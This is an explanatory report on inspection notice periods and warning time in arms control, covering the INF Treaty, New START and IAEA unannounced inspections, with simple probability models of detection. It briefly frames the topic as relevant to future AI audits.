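# Notice Periods and Foreknowledge of Inspections in Arms Control, and What They Imply for AI Audits

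## What an inspection notice reveals, and how warning time affects detection

An inspection notice is the message that an inspecting state or organisation sends to another state before its inspectors arrive. Most arms control agreements that allow on-site inspection require one. The notice allows time to clear the aircraft, meet the inspectors and take them to the site, but it also gives a state that is breaking the agreement some time to remove the evidence. States have gained more time than the rules allow by learning of inspection plans early and by delaying inspectors at the gate. How much advance warning lowers the chance of detection depends on what the state learns, when it learns it, and how long the evidence takes to hide. Proposals to inspect AI data centres and audit AI developers raise the same problem, though the inspected party is often a company.

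### How an on-site inspection works

Before an inspection, the state usually declares the facilities and items that the agreement covers, such as missiles or stocks of uranium, and inspectors then compare this list with what they find. A facility that the state leaves off the list is called an undeclared site. New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required detailed declarations. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), each side had to put a unique identifier on every missile, launcher and bomber and notify the other when a missile or bomber moved. An inspector who read an identifier at a base could therefore check whether that missile was supposed to be there.

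States verify arms control treaties partly through "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other remote sensors that one state uses to watch another from outside its territory. Declarations can make these sensors more useful. Under New START, for example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left its Votkinsk plant, so that US satellites could follow it. Remote sensors detect little of what happens indoors, so on-site inspections help most there. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) calls these inspections potentially critical where satellites are unlikely to detect a breach, but also describes each one as a snapshot of one place at one time.

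The Inspection Protocol of the INF Treaty, a US–Soviet missile treaty, sets out how inspections worked (the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, keeps a copy online). Inspectors flew to an agreed airport, called the point of entry: Moscow or Irkutsk in the Soviet Union, Washington or San Francisco in the United States. There they met the in-country escort, officials of the inspected side who could accompany them until they left the country. The escort examined their equipment, and the inspected side took them to the site. For most kinds of inspection, the escort then told the team leader how many treaty missiles and launchers the site held and handed over a diagram showing where they were. The team had 24 hours to inspect the site, plus up to eight more if the escort agreed.

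Most of the record on notice comes from five inspection regimes:

- The INF Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, as the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* sets out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as the first treaty between the two countries to include intrusive inspections. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, according to the Atomic Archive's page *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and the treaty ended that August.
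- New START took effect on 5 February 2011, and the parties extended it in 2021 for five years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records. Russia exempted its facilities from inspection on 8 August 2022, as Interfax (2022) reported, and suspended the treaty in February 2023, according to NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, as Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found still no negotiations on a replacement in December 2026, after the US, Russian and Chinese presidents had met in Shenzhen.
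- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has existed since 1957 and still inspects civilian nuclear plants, mostly under agreements that follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and still operating, bans chemical weapons and has its own inspectorate in The Hague.
- The UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It inspected until 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, inspected from November 2002 to March 2003, and neither body exists today.

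### Four things a notice can disclose

A notice can disclose that inspectors are coming, when they will arrive, which site they will visit and what they will examine there. Agreements differ in which of these a notice includes, and the INF protocol had two kinds of notice. When inspectors came to watch or confirm the destruction of missiles, the notice named the site and the type of inspection. When they came to check for hidden missiles, the notice gave their names, their time of arrival at the point of entry and the hour at which the team leader would name the site, but not the site itself. This second kind is a notice of arrival, and the site designation is the moment when the inspected party learns the site.

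The IAEA uses a fuller notice for "complementary access", a visit to a place outside the routine inspection points. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), this notice must be in writing and state the reasons for access and the planned activities. By contrast, the operator learns of an unannounced inspection only when the inspectors arrive.

Arms control agreements often make public what inspectors will examine, long before any notice goes out. INF inspectors could look inside structures, containers and vehicles only if these were large enough to hold a treaty missile, a missile stage or its equipment. IAEA inspectors on routine visits have access only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant and to its records. A state can therefore learn from the rules where inspectors will not look, even if the dates and places of inspections are secret. If the state also receives a list of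 inspectors and many of them specialize in one technology, it can guess what they are looking for and perhaps where they will go.

Withholding the site from the notice also gives only limited protection. A state with one violating site can clean it up whenever inspectors are on their way, without knowing their destination. Withholding the site does make this more disruptive, because the state must interrupt the forbidden activity at every arrival, in every place where it goes on, and satellites or informants might notice any of these interruptions. Cleaning up fails outright only where it takes longer than the period between notice of arrival and access.

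### Warning time and where it comes from

Warning time is the time between when the inspected party learns of a target, officially or not, and when inspectors get access to it. Clean-up time is the time a violator needs to remove or disguise the evidence at a site. If warning time is longer than clean-up time, the inspectors arrive too late. Clean-up time depends on the kind of evidence. A person can carry a box of documents out of a building in minutes, and a missile on a truck can leave within hours, but a production line bolted to the floor may take weeks to dismantle. Some evidence, called a residual trace, survives a thorough cleaning. For example, IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can show what material people handled there.

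Warning time comes from official notice, leaks and delays at the site. In a hypothetical case, the rules let the inspected state learn the site six hours before the team arrives, but an official in the inspectorate leaks the plan three days before that notice. Guards then hold the team at the gate for four hours while they telephone the capital. The state has 72 + 6 + 4 = 82 hours of warning, of which the rules granted six. Shortening the official notice to two hours would reduce the total to 78. A violator who needed a day to empty the building would have enough time from the leak alone.

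The leak in this case gave the state foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of an inspection's time, place or object that the rules did not give it. Foreknowledge can come from a spy, but also from a hotel booking or a habit of visiting sites in a fixed order. When a state delays inspectors at the gate, they know that the visit was compromised, and they can report the refusal and treat whatever they then find with suspicion. If a leak succeeds, they see only a clean site and count the visit as evidence that the state is complying.

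Rules can also make warning time less useful to a violator without shortening it. A movement freeze, which treaties call "pre-inspection restrictions", bans taking relevant items out of a designated site before inspectors arrive. For one kind of visit, the New START annex on inspections, in the copy published by NTI, refers to the missiles and bombers present when those restrictions took effect, so the inspection covers what was there then and not only what is left on arrival. During a freeze, a violator can still hide or destroy items inside the site. A violator who knows in advance which site will be inspected can also remove items before the freeze begins.

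### Why regimes give notice at all

Negotiators have kept notice for several reasons, even if it helps cheats. These reasons do not all require a notice to reveal the same information.

The host needs some notice simply to arrange travel. INF inspectors needed visas, which the host issued in advance to everyone on an agreed list, and an aircraft with diplomatic clearance. Their own side had to submit a flight plan at least six hours before the plane took off for the host country. The inspected side then provided vehicles, meals, lodging and medical care. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), an inspection protocol reproduced in UK law, also requires the inspected state to transport the team. The host therefore has to know that a team is coming and roughly when, but nobody needs to know the destination until the team is ready to leave the airport.

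Safety preparations depend on the site, because a missile base and a uranium plant have different hazards, and the operator may have to halt work or find protective clothing. But the time required is short. The INF protocol allowed one hour after arrival at the site for briefings and safety procedures together. The IAEA's right to carry out some routine inspections without advance notice also suggests that nuclear plant operators can receive visitors safely at short notice, at least once they have had time to prepare a standing procedure.

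Protecting secrets is the reason for notice that conflicts most directly with detection. A base may hold equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty and that its owner does not want a rival to see. Agreements deal with this through managed access, which means negotiated limits on what inspectors see. The IAEA allows such arrangements to protect sensitive nuclear know-how and commercial information and to meet safety or security requirements, provided that inspectors can still credibly establish that no undeclared activity is taking place. The host needs time to shroud a machine or close a file, but covering a violation looks the same from outside as covering a legitimate secret and takes about as long.

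All of these notice periods reflect state sovereignty. As The Foreign Service Journal points out, the inspected party is a sovereign nation and must agree to every element of the inspection. The Arms Control Association notes that for most of the Cold War the United States insisted on on-site inspection and the Soviet Union rejected it. Reciprocity also favors notice. In a treaty between two powers, each side writes rules that the other will use at its own bases, so a government that wants surprise inspections abroad has to accept them at home. Even the IAEA can conduct only part of its routine inspections unannounced, as a supplementary measure. Notice periods are therefore better understood as a concession that inspecting states made to gain access than as a technical requirement of inspection.

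### The chance of catching a violation

A simple model shows what that price can amount to. Suppose a state has N declared sites, v of which hide a violation, and inspectors visit k different sites a year, chosen at random. The number of ways to choose the k sites is C(N, k), which equals N!/(k!(N−k)!). Of these choices, C(N−v, k) contain only clean sites. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every violating site, so the chance of picking at least one is

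P = 1 − C(N−v, k) / C(N, k)

With a single violating site, this reduces to k/N. If N = 50 and k = 10, the chance of picking that site is 10/50, or 20% a year. If the inspectors draw a new random sample each year, the chance that they miss it three years running is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the chance of picking it at least once is about 49%. With three violating sites, inspectors miss all of them only if all three are among the 40 sites they do not visit. The probability of that is (40 × 39 × 38)/(50 × 49 × 48), or about 0.504, so the chance of picking at least one is about 50% a year.

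Inspectors can detect a violation only if they pick the right site while the evidence is still there. The IAEA makes a related distinction in its statistics between selection probability, the chance of choosing a defective item or of looking while evidence of an event is still detectable, and identification probability, the chance of recognising the defect once the inspector has it in hand. Detection probability combines the two. Suppose that half of all inspections leak, independently of one another, and that a leak always gives the violator time for a complete clean-up, while the official notice alone does not. Suppose also that inspectors always recognise evidence when they see it. A single violating site then faces a 10% chance of detection a year and about 27% over three years. With three violating sites, the chance of detecting at least one is about 27% a year, allowing for years in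 which inspectors pick two or three of them and only some of those visits leak.

| Violating sites (of 50) | One year, no leaks | One year, half leak | Three years, no leaks | Three years, half leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 49% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% | 87% | 62% |

If half of ten inspections leak, the inspectorate will find about as much as it would with five that never leak, though it still pays for ten. If it doesn't know about the leaks, it will also treat a clean record as stronger evidence of compliance than it is. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking it equally likely that the state has one violating site or none, and three years pass without a finding. The analyst should now put the chance of a violation at about 34% if no inspection leaked, and about 42% if half of them did.

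More inspections cannot fully make up for evidence lost to advance warning. The IAEA has a formula for how many items to check in a group, such as containers of uranium in a store: n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the number of items in the group, D is the number of defective items and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Its common "low", "medium" and "high" verification levels correspond to detection chances of 20%, 50% and 90%. For 50 sites with one violation, the formula gives 10, 25 and 45 visits, but these figures hold only if the evidence survives. If half of the visits leak and every leak leads to a full clean-up, visiting all 50 sites in a year finds the violation only half the time. More visits can raise the chance of finding it only up to the chance that the evidence survives.

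Real treaties have allowed proportions of roughly this size or larger. New START permitted 18 inspections a year, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 35 Russian facilities subject to them. If each visit had gone to a different facility chosen at random, a single violating facility would have had about a 51% chance of being inspected each year. START I, its predecessor, allowed 28 short-notice inspections for around 70 facilities, which gives 40%. These percentages only indicate scale, because inspectors do not choose at random and New START divided its visits into ten at operating bases and eight at other locations. After Russia closed its facilities to inspectors in August 2022, k for the US side was zero.

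The chance of detection also affects whether a state decides to cheat. Edward Warner, the US Defense Secretary's representative in the New START negotiations, told senators that inspections would deter cheating because each side knows that the other can uncover discrepancies, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reported. That argument depends on the would-be violator's own estimate of its chance of being caught. A state with a source inside the inspectorate knows that this chance is lower than the published quota implies, so a leak weakens deterrence even in years when no inspector visits the violating site.

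### What changes when the assumptions fail

Of these assumptions, inspectors would most like to drop the random choice of sites. If satellite images or a defector narrow the search to 20 of the 50 sites, and the violating one is among them, ten visits find it half the time instead of a fifth. If inspectors instead visit all 50 sites before returning to any, then within five years they are certain to reach a violation that stays put, compared with a 67% chance if they draw sites at random each year. But a state that notices the pattern can move the forbidden items to a site the inspectors have just left and keep them there safely for years.

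Leaks are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a state that has recruited one well-placed official may see every inspection plan, while other states may see none. Suppose there is an even chance that a state has such a source for three years. On average, half of the inspections still leak. With three violating sites, though, the chance of detection over three years drops from 62% to 44%, because either every inspection leaks or none does. If instead the half that leak always include the visits to violating sites, inspectors find nothing, and an investigation that counted leaked plans would still report a 50% rate.

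The assumption that clean-up is always complete is the least favourable to inspectors, and it will often be too strong. If only half of the leaks leave the violator enough time to finish, a single violating site faces a 15% chance of detection a year instead of 10%, and about 39% over three years. Residual traces or satellite images of trucks leaving would raise the chance further, as would mistakes made in a hurry, which the model leaves out. However, the 20% baseline assumes that the official notice is shorter than the clean-up time. That is doubtful for documents or computer files under almost any notice period, and where it is false, the chance of finding them is close to zero whether or not anyone leaks the plan.

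Violations may also be brief. The IAEA accounts for this with "persistence times", the periods during which evidence of an event remains detectable. If an activity leaves traces for 30 days and the inspectors arrive on a random day of the year, they have about an 8% chance of arriving while the traces remain. Combined with the 20% chance that they visit the right site, their overall chance of finding the traces is less than 2%.

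All of these figures concern declared sites. An undeclared site is not among the N, so inspectors who draw only from the declared list will never pick it, however many visits they make and however well they keep their plans secret. To reach it, they need information that points to it and a right to go there. Challenge inspections serve this purpose by letting a state that suspects another request an inspection of any site, declared or not.

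## Naming the site only after arrival: the INF Treaty and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the host of an inspection to be able to arrange travel without learning early which site to clean up. Under the INF Treaty, the inspecting side therefore announced first that a team was coming, and the team leader named the site only after landing. New START, signed in 2010, kept this arrangement but allowed more time at most stages.

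### The two clocks

The INF timings come from the Inspection Protocol of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the US Senate before it voted on the treaty, explains New START's protocol and annexes clause by clause. The INF column below covers inspections for forbidden missiles at declared and former missile sites.

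| Step | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of arrival | At least 16 hours before the estimated landing | At least 32 hours before landing, sent in working hours |
| Site designation | 4 to 24 hours after the estimated landing | Within 4 hours of landing |
| Movement freeze | Within 1 hour of the time set for designation | Within 1 hour of the time set for designation |
| Delivery to the site | Within 9 hours of the time set for designation | Within 24 hours of the time set for designation |
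| Briefing and safety | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour |
| Time on site | 24 hours, plus up to 8 by agreement | Usually 24 hours, 30 at air bases, and as long as needed to count warheads; most visits can run up to 8 hours longer by agreement |

Suppose a government gives the minimum notice, at 08:00 on a Monday. Under the INF Treaty, its team lands at midnight and can name the site from 04:00 on Tuesday. If it names the site then, the host must freeze the site by 05:00 and deliver the team by 13:00, and the inspection starts by 14:00, 30 hours after the notice. Under New START, the team lands at 16:00 on Tuesday and names the site by 20:00. The freeze begins by 21:00, the team reaches the site by 20:00 on Wednesday, and the inspection starts by 21:00, 61 hours after the notice. The host knows the site for at most 10 of the 30 hours under the INF Treaty and 25 of the 61 under New START, and the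 site is frozen for all but the first hour of that time.

The deadline for the freeze runs from the designation time given in the notice of arrival, even if the team leader names the site earlier. An INF team leader who named the site two hours early could therefore give the host up to three hours to drive missiles out, so it made sense to wait.

The notice of arrival named the airport, and INF teams had to enter through the point of entry closest to their target. If a notice named Irkutsk, Soviet officials could rule out every site nearer to Moscow. Teams landing in Moscow could still go to any of 72 missile bases and support facilities in the western Soviet Union, according to *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a chapter in a history of the treaty's inspections. New START also has two points of entry in each country, each with its own list of sites, so its notices narrowed the search in the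 same way.

An INF notice also listed the inspectors. Each side drew its teams from a list of up to 200 people, and the host could refuse anyone on it. New START raised the limit to 300 and allowed a host to object only to people under criminal indictment on its territory, people it had convicted or expelled, and people who had broken the inspection rules. A host could no longer reject an inspector for knowing too much about a particular missile.

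### What the freeze covers

Under the INF Treaty, the freeze barred the host from removing missiles, missile stages, launchers or support equipment from the site until the inspectors arrived. The inspectors could then patrol the perimeter, stand at the exits and look into any departing vehicle big enough to carry a treaty item. A team had at most ten members, who could split into groups of two or more, so it could watch no more than five places at once.

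New START's freeze had to cover more activities, because the treaty limits warheads as well as missiles. A crew could take a warhead off a missile without anything large leaving the base. The pre-inspection restrictions therefore also limit opening silo doors and launcher hatches, working on missile warheads and bomber weapons, and moving missile submarines.

Neither treaty placed inspectors at the site during the journey, so the host enforced the freeze itself and the other side could check only from a distance. The rules also left gaps at New START bases made up of separate areas joined by roads. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, those roads are not part of the inspection site, and the freeze does not apply to a container or vehicle on them until it reaches one of the areas during the inspection.

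The hour before the freeze was also a gap, but using it was risky. A violator who emptied a site in that hour, or during the day before designation, had to move the missile by road, where a satellite could photograph it. The INF Treaty allowed missiles only in listed areas, at listed facilities or in transit between them, and from 1991 it allowed none. A treaty missile photographed anywhere else was a violation, regardless of what inspectors then found at the base.

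### Why New START allowed a day for travel

INF hosts had nine hours to take a team from the airport to the site, and they could meet that deadline only by air. As *INF Short-Notice Inspections* describes, both countries set aside aircraft for these trips, and the United States flew Soviet inspectors in military transports. People called these visits "short-notice" inspections because of the nine-hour limit, although the host knew a day in advance that a team was coming.

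According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, negotiators chose a 24-hour deadline so that inspectors could travel safely and fewer teams would arrive late because of weather or transport problems. A longer deadline may also help inspectors, because a stalling host can more easily blame the weather if storms regularly make hosts miss a tight deadline.

Under New START, the host knows the target for 15 hours longer than under the INF Treaty. I think this does little to weaken checks on the things that New START counts, provided that the host respects the freeze. Nobody can move a silo, satellites can detect a submarine leaving port, and the rules bar crews from working on the warheads. The host could still use the extra time to hide small objects or destroy records, but New START inspectors were not looking for those. If a treaty relied on documents as evidence,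 24 hours would be too long, and nine would hardly be better.

### A base that is half empty

A host could also respond to a notice of arrival by sending most of its missiles away, so that the inspectors spent one of their yearly visits on a nearly empty base. New START has a rule against this. After the team leader designates a base, the escort must report how many of its deployed missiles or bombers are there. The team gains extra options if the share is below

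- 50% of the deployed ICBMs (land-based intercontinental missiles) at an ICBM base,
- 30% of the deployed missiles at a submarine base, or
- 70% of the deployed bombers at an air base.

Under New START, if the host reports that fewer than half of an ICBM base's deployed missiles are present (19 or fewer at a base with 40), the inspecting party can inspect the base anyway, choose another site served by the same airport, or fly home without using up any of its quota. The thresholds probably reflect how each force operates, since submarines spend much of their time at sea.

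The presence rule does more to protect the inspection quota than to preserve evidence. A host can hide four suspect missiles out of 40 by moving them out before the freeze, and still stay far above the threshold. But it cannot empty the base to waste the visit, and it has to give a figure that the inspectors can check when they arrive.

### Choosing the missile after the host has declared its warheads

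The last and most sensitive choice is which missile to inspect. START I, New START's predecessor, counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, so inspectors need a way to check individual missiles without taking every one apart.

At the base, the escort tells the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile there carries, and the team leader then designates one missile. The host opens it enough for the inspectors to count the objects on its front section, though the host may cover these objects to protect their design. If the host says an object is not a nuclear warhead (if it is a decoy or ballast, for example), the inspectors can check this with radiation detectors. They can also read the missile's unique identifier, which makes it harder to substitute a different missile. At air bases, the inspectors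 designate three bombers, which they would normally expect to carry no nuclear weapons because neither country keeps its bombers loaded from day to day.

The host commits to its declaration before it knows what the inspectors will check. A host that wants to understate its warheads must do so without knowing which missile the team will pick, and the freeze stops it from correcting the load afterwards. If 6 of 60 missiles at a base carry more warheads than declared, a single random pick has a 10% chance of finding one. If every base cheated at that rate, ten such visits in a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, by the same calculation as for choosing sites. Advance warning reduces these chances only if the host can reload the missiles or correct its declaration before the freeze.

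### How many inspections the treaties allowed

Quotas limited how often a host faced this procedure. Under the INF Treaty, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. No more than half of a year's inspections could take place in any one country that hosted the other side's missiles, such as West Germany. In each of the first three years, the United States could have inspected at most 20 of the 72 sites served from Moscow, or 28%.

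These visits followed a much more thorough first round. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, both sides could inspect nearly all the listed facilities except missile factories. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two countries used these baseline inspections to establish the size and location of each other's forces. Later visits could therefore look for changes from a list that had already been checked.

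New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections of bases with deployed missiles and bombers, and a country could visit no more than two facilities twice in a year. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections of places such as storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and formerly declared facilities. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections when visits stopped in 2020. Their combined quota for nine full years was 324, so both seem to have used nearly all of their inspections.

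New START teams could also visit two sites in one trip, whereas an INF team on a short-notice inspection had to return to the airport after its visit and leave the country within 24 hours. The New START team leader had to announce the plan for a second visit within four hours of landing, then name the second site before finishing the paperwork at the first. The host got no new 32-hour notice, so the second visit took the inspectors less time and gave the host less warning, though the host already knew that a team was in the country and might go to another base.

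### Inspectors who lived at the factory gate

The INF Treaty also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. Because they were already on site, their inspections needed no notice of arrival. The Americans went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in the Urals, which assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one from the banned SS-20. The Soviet inspectors went to the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, recalls that 30 Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 and checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile.

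The inspectors watched one main gate, called the portal, and put sensors on no more than two other exits. The plant had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to be a banned missile before it reached the gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles, and trucks too small or too light to carry such a missile could leave without further checks. If the plant declared that a container held a permitted missile, the inspectors could measure the container and take images of its contents. They could also look inside such a container eight times a year.

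Inspectors at the gate saw every large shipment instead of a sample, so a violator gained nothing by learning an inspection's date. But they had no right to see what happened inside the factory, and a missile built somewhere else would not pass them. Each country also had to host a foreign team for years. The arrangement suited the INF Treaty because every missile of the type in question had to leave a known building.

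For at most its first three years, the INF Treaty also allowed checks by satellite. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to display its road-mobile long-range missiles at a chosen base. Because no inspection team had to travel, the host had only six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles on their launchers into the open. It had to leave them there to be photographed until 12 hours after the request.

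New START has no resident inspectors and relies instead on identifiers, visits to bases and notices of missiles leaving the plants. The Congressional Research Service described its monitoring as less costly and complex than START I's, which was one of the two presidents' goals. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) criticized the new measures as less rigorous and argued that verification should become more reliable as the number of deployed warheads falls. That criticism has merit for production, where the gate inspectors had seen everything. But New START's inspectors checked a missile's actual warhead load against a specific declaration, which START I's counting rules did not provide.

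### The 9M729, a missile that site inspections did not find

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range forbidden by the INF Treaty. This is the best-known accusation of cheating on the treaty, and it did not come from an inspection. The United States later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge and said the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit.

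By then nobody had the right to inspect. The treaty's ban had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001 after 13 years. The U.S. State Department noted that either side could still convene the commission that the treaty had set up to resolve disputes. The United States could raise its complaint there, but doing so gave it no access to a base or factory.

Even if inspections had still been running, the INF rules would have been poorly suited to finding this missile. Short-notice inspections covered only bases and support facilities that the treaty listed or had once listed, and excluded factories, so a new missile could be kept at bases that had never been listed. If inspectors had found the missile in a launch canister that Russia declared held a missile not subject to the treaty, they could have examined only the outside. They could have measured the canister and used radiation detectors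 on it, but neither would have shown the missile's range.

The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out, so the most direct evidence came from flight tests. Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed countries to test cruise missiles from fixed launchers if the missiles were not meant for use on land. According to Coats, Russia combined the two kinds of test to develop a mobile missile of forbidden range while making each test look permissible. The US case thus rested on intelligence that outsiders could not fully check.

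Shortening the nine-hour journey or the 16-hour notice would not have helped with any of this. The inspections still constrained a violator while they lasted, because it could not safely use the listed bases and had to keep a secret force elsewhere, where satellites might find it. The dispute was unresolved when the treaty ended in August 2019.

### Refusing the notice: New START from 2020 to 2026

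New START's inspections failed in a different way, while its rules on sites, time limits and quotas were still in force. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022 by notifying Russia of an inspection, Russia refused and declared all its inspectable facilities temporarily exempt.

Russia relied on a clause that lets a party exempt facilities from inspection in exceptional circumstances. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives the examples of an air base supporting military operations and a site damaged by a natural disaster, and it records an understanding that exemptions would be infrequent. Russia exempted every facility at once, which went far beyond these examples. It argued that Western sanctions and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from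 reaching the United States, so resuming visits would favour the Americans. Washington replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming.

The dispute showed how much the procedure depends on the host, which has to issue visas, approve the flight plan, meet the team and take it to the site. A host that refuses to do any one of these can stop the inspection before the team has named a site. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in non-compliance, and a State Department spokesperson said that Russia's refusal "threatens the viability of US-Russian nuclear arms control". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the statement and argues that Vladimir Putin's suspension of the treaty that February merely confirmed existing Russian policy.

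Russia's refusal to allow inspections meant that the United States could no longer check the declared warhead load of any individual missile, and its confidence in Russia's figures would decline with each year without a visit. The refusal did not show that Russia was hiding extra warheads. A state with nothing to hide might also block visits to gain leverage, and relations had collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

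Inspections had not resumed when New START expired on 5 February 2026. With no successor in force, neither country has a right to inspect the other's strategic nuclear forces. Both can still use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

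## Random and unannounced inspections by the IAEA

Under the INF Treaty and New START, the host learned that a team was coming before it learned where the team would go. The IAEA can seldom hide the destination, but it can hide the date. Most countries have only a few nuclear plants, and a country with one enrichment plant knows where inspectors interested in enrichment will go. If a violation takes weeks to carry out and days to undo, and inspectors may arrive on any day, two hours of warning does little to help the operator. If the visit falls on the same date every month, cutting the official notice from a week to a day changes very little, because the operator already knows when to stop.

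Random timing can even make up for longer notice. At some fuel plants, the operator must declare what it has made before it knows whether inspectors will come, and must keep the items on site for a few days. Even with a day's notice, there is then little it can safely change.

### The notice rules

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement with states that have given up nuclear weapons, sets minimum notice periods for inspections in paragraph 83 and allows some unannounced inspections in paragraph 84. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that states can choose to accept, adds the right of complementary access.

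| Visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a plant (other than a reactor) or sealed store with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection of reactors and other plants | One week |
| Unannounced routine inspection | None |
| Check of nuclear material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours |
| Check of a state's first declaration, or of a plant's design | One week |
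| Complementary access | 24 hours |
| Complementary access elsewhere on a site where inspectors are already working | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

A notice under paragraph 83 has to name the inspectors, the plants and the period of the visit, and for inspectors coming from abroad also the place and time of their arrival, so it tells the state far more than an INF notice of arrival did. The required notice periods are minimums. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014), most notices go out a week ahead, but they can go out a month ahead or less than a day ahead, depending on the plant and what the state has agreed.

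Paragraph 84 lets the IAEA make a portion of its routine inspections without any notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The same paragraph limits the surprise by requiring the IAEA to take the plant's operating schedule into account and, whenever practicable, to tell the state the general periods in which it expects to make announced and unannounced visits. A violator who learns that the year's only unannounced visit will come in March could begin on 1 April and face only announced visits for the next nine months. The paragraph also covers only routine inspections, which give access to the agreed strategic points of a declared plant.

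Inspectors can use the two-hour rule for complementary access without making a separate trip. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), the rule applies when they request access in conjunction with an inspection or a check of the plant's design. In one case described in the IAEA guide, inspectors were checking the design of a research reactor when, at the opening meeting on their second day, they handed over a letter asking to see the site's waste treatment and storage buildings. The state had known for some time that inspectors would be there, but had no official warning that they would ask to see those buildings.

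Elsewhere, the 24-hour rule applies to "any location specified by the Agency", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. However, Iran and Syria have each delayed access to undeclared sites for much longer than 24 hours. Notice can also be longer in a cooperative state. The IAEA guide mentions a uranium mine where notice is usually longer than 24 hours because the site is so remote that inspectors need a chartered flight. At a shut-down power station, notice arrived late in the day, after all the staff had gone home, so the IAEA agreed to send future notices for such places early in the day. This makes visits easier to arrange, but it also gives anyone with something to hide a full working day to hide it.

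### Two hours to open a centrifuge hall

The IAEA's best-established form of unannounced inspection was developed because centrifuge plants that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium. These plants spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Pipes link the centrifuges in long chains called cascades, and an operator can reach far higher enrichment by reconnecting the pipes. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or more. It aims to detect within a month the production of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which it treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

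An inspector can best check how the cascades are connected by going into the hall, but the owners closely guard their centrifuge designs. From November 1980 to March 1983, the countries with centrifuge technology negotiated a solution in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. According to Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, the participants were the United States, Japan, Australia, the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), the IAEA, and Euratom, which inspects nuclear plants for the European Community.

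The participants agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access", under which operators must let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request. Inspectors can make the request during an announced inspection or on a surprise visit. For plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (a measure of enrichment effort), they expected 4 to 12 such entries a year, in addition to 12 to 15 routine visits to the areas outside the halls.

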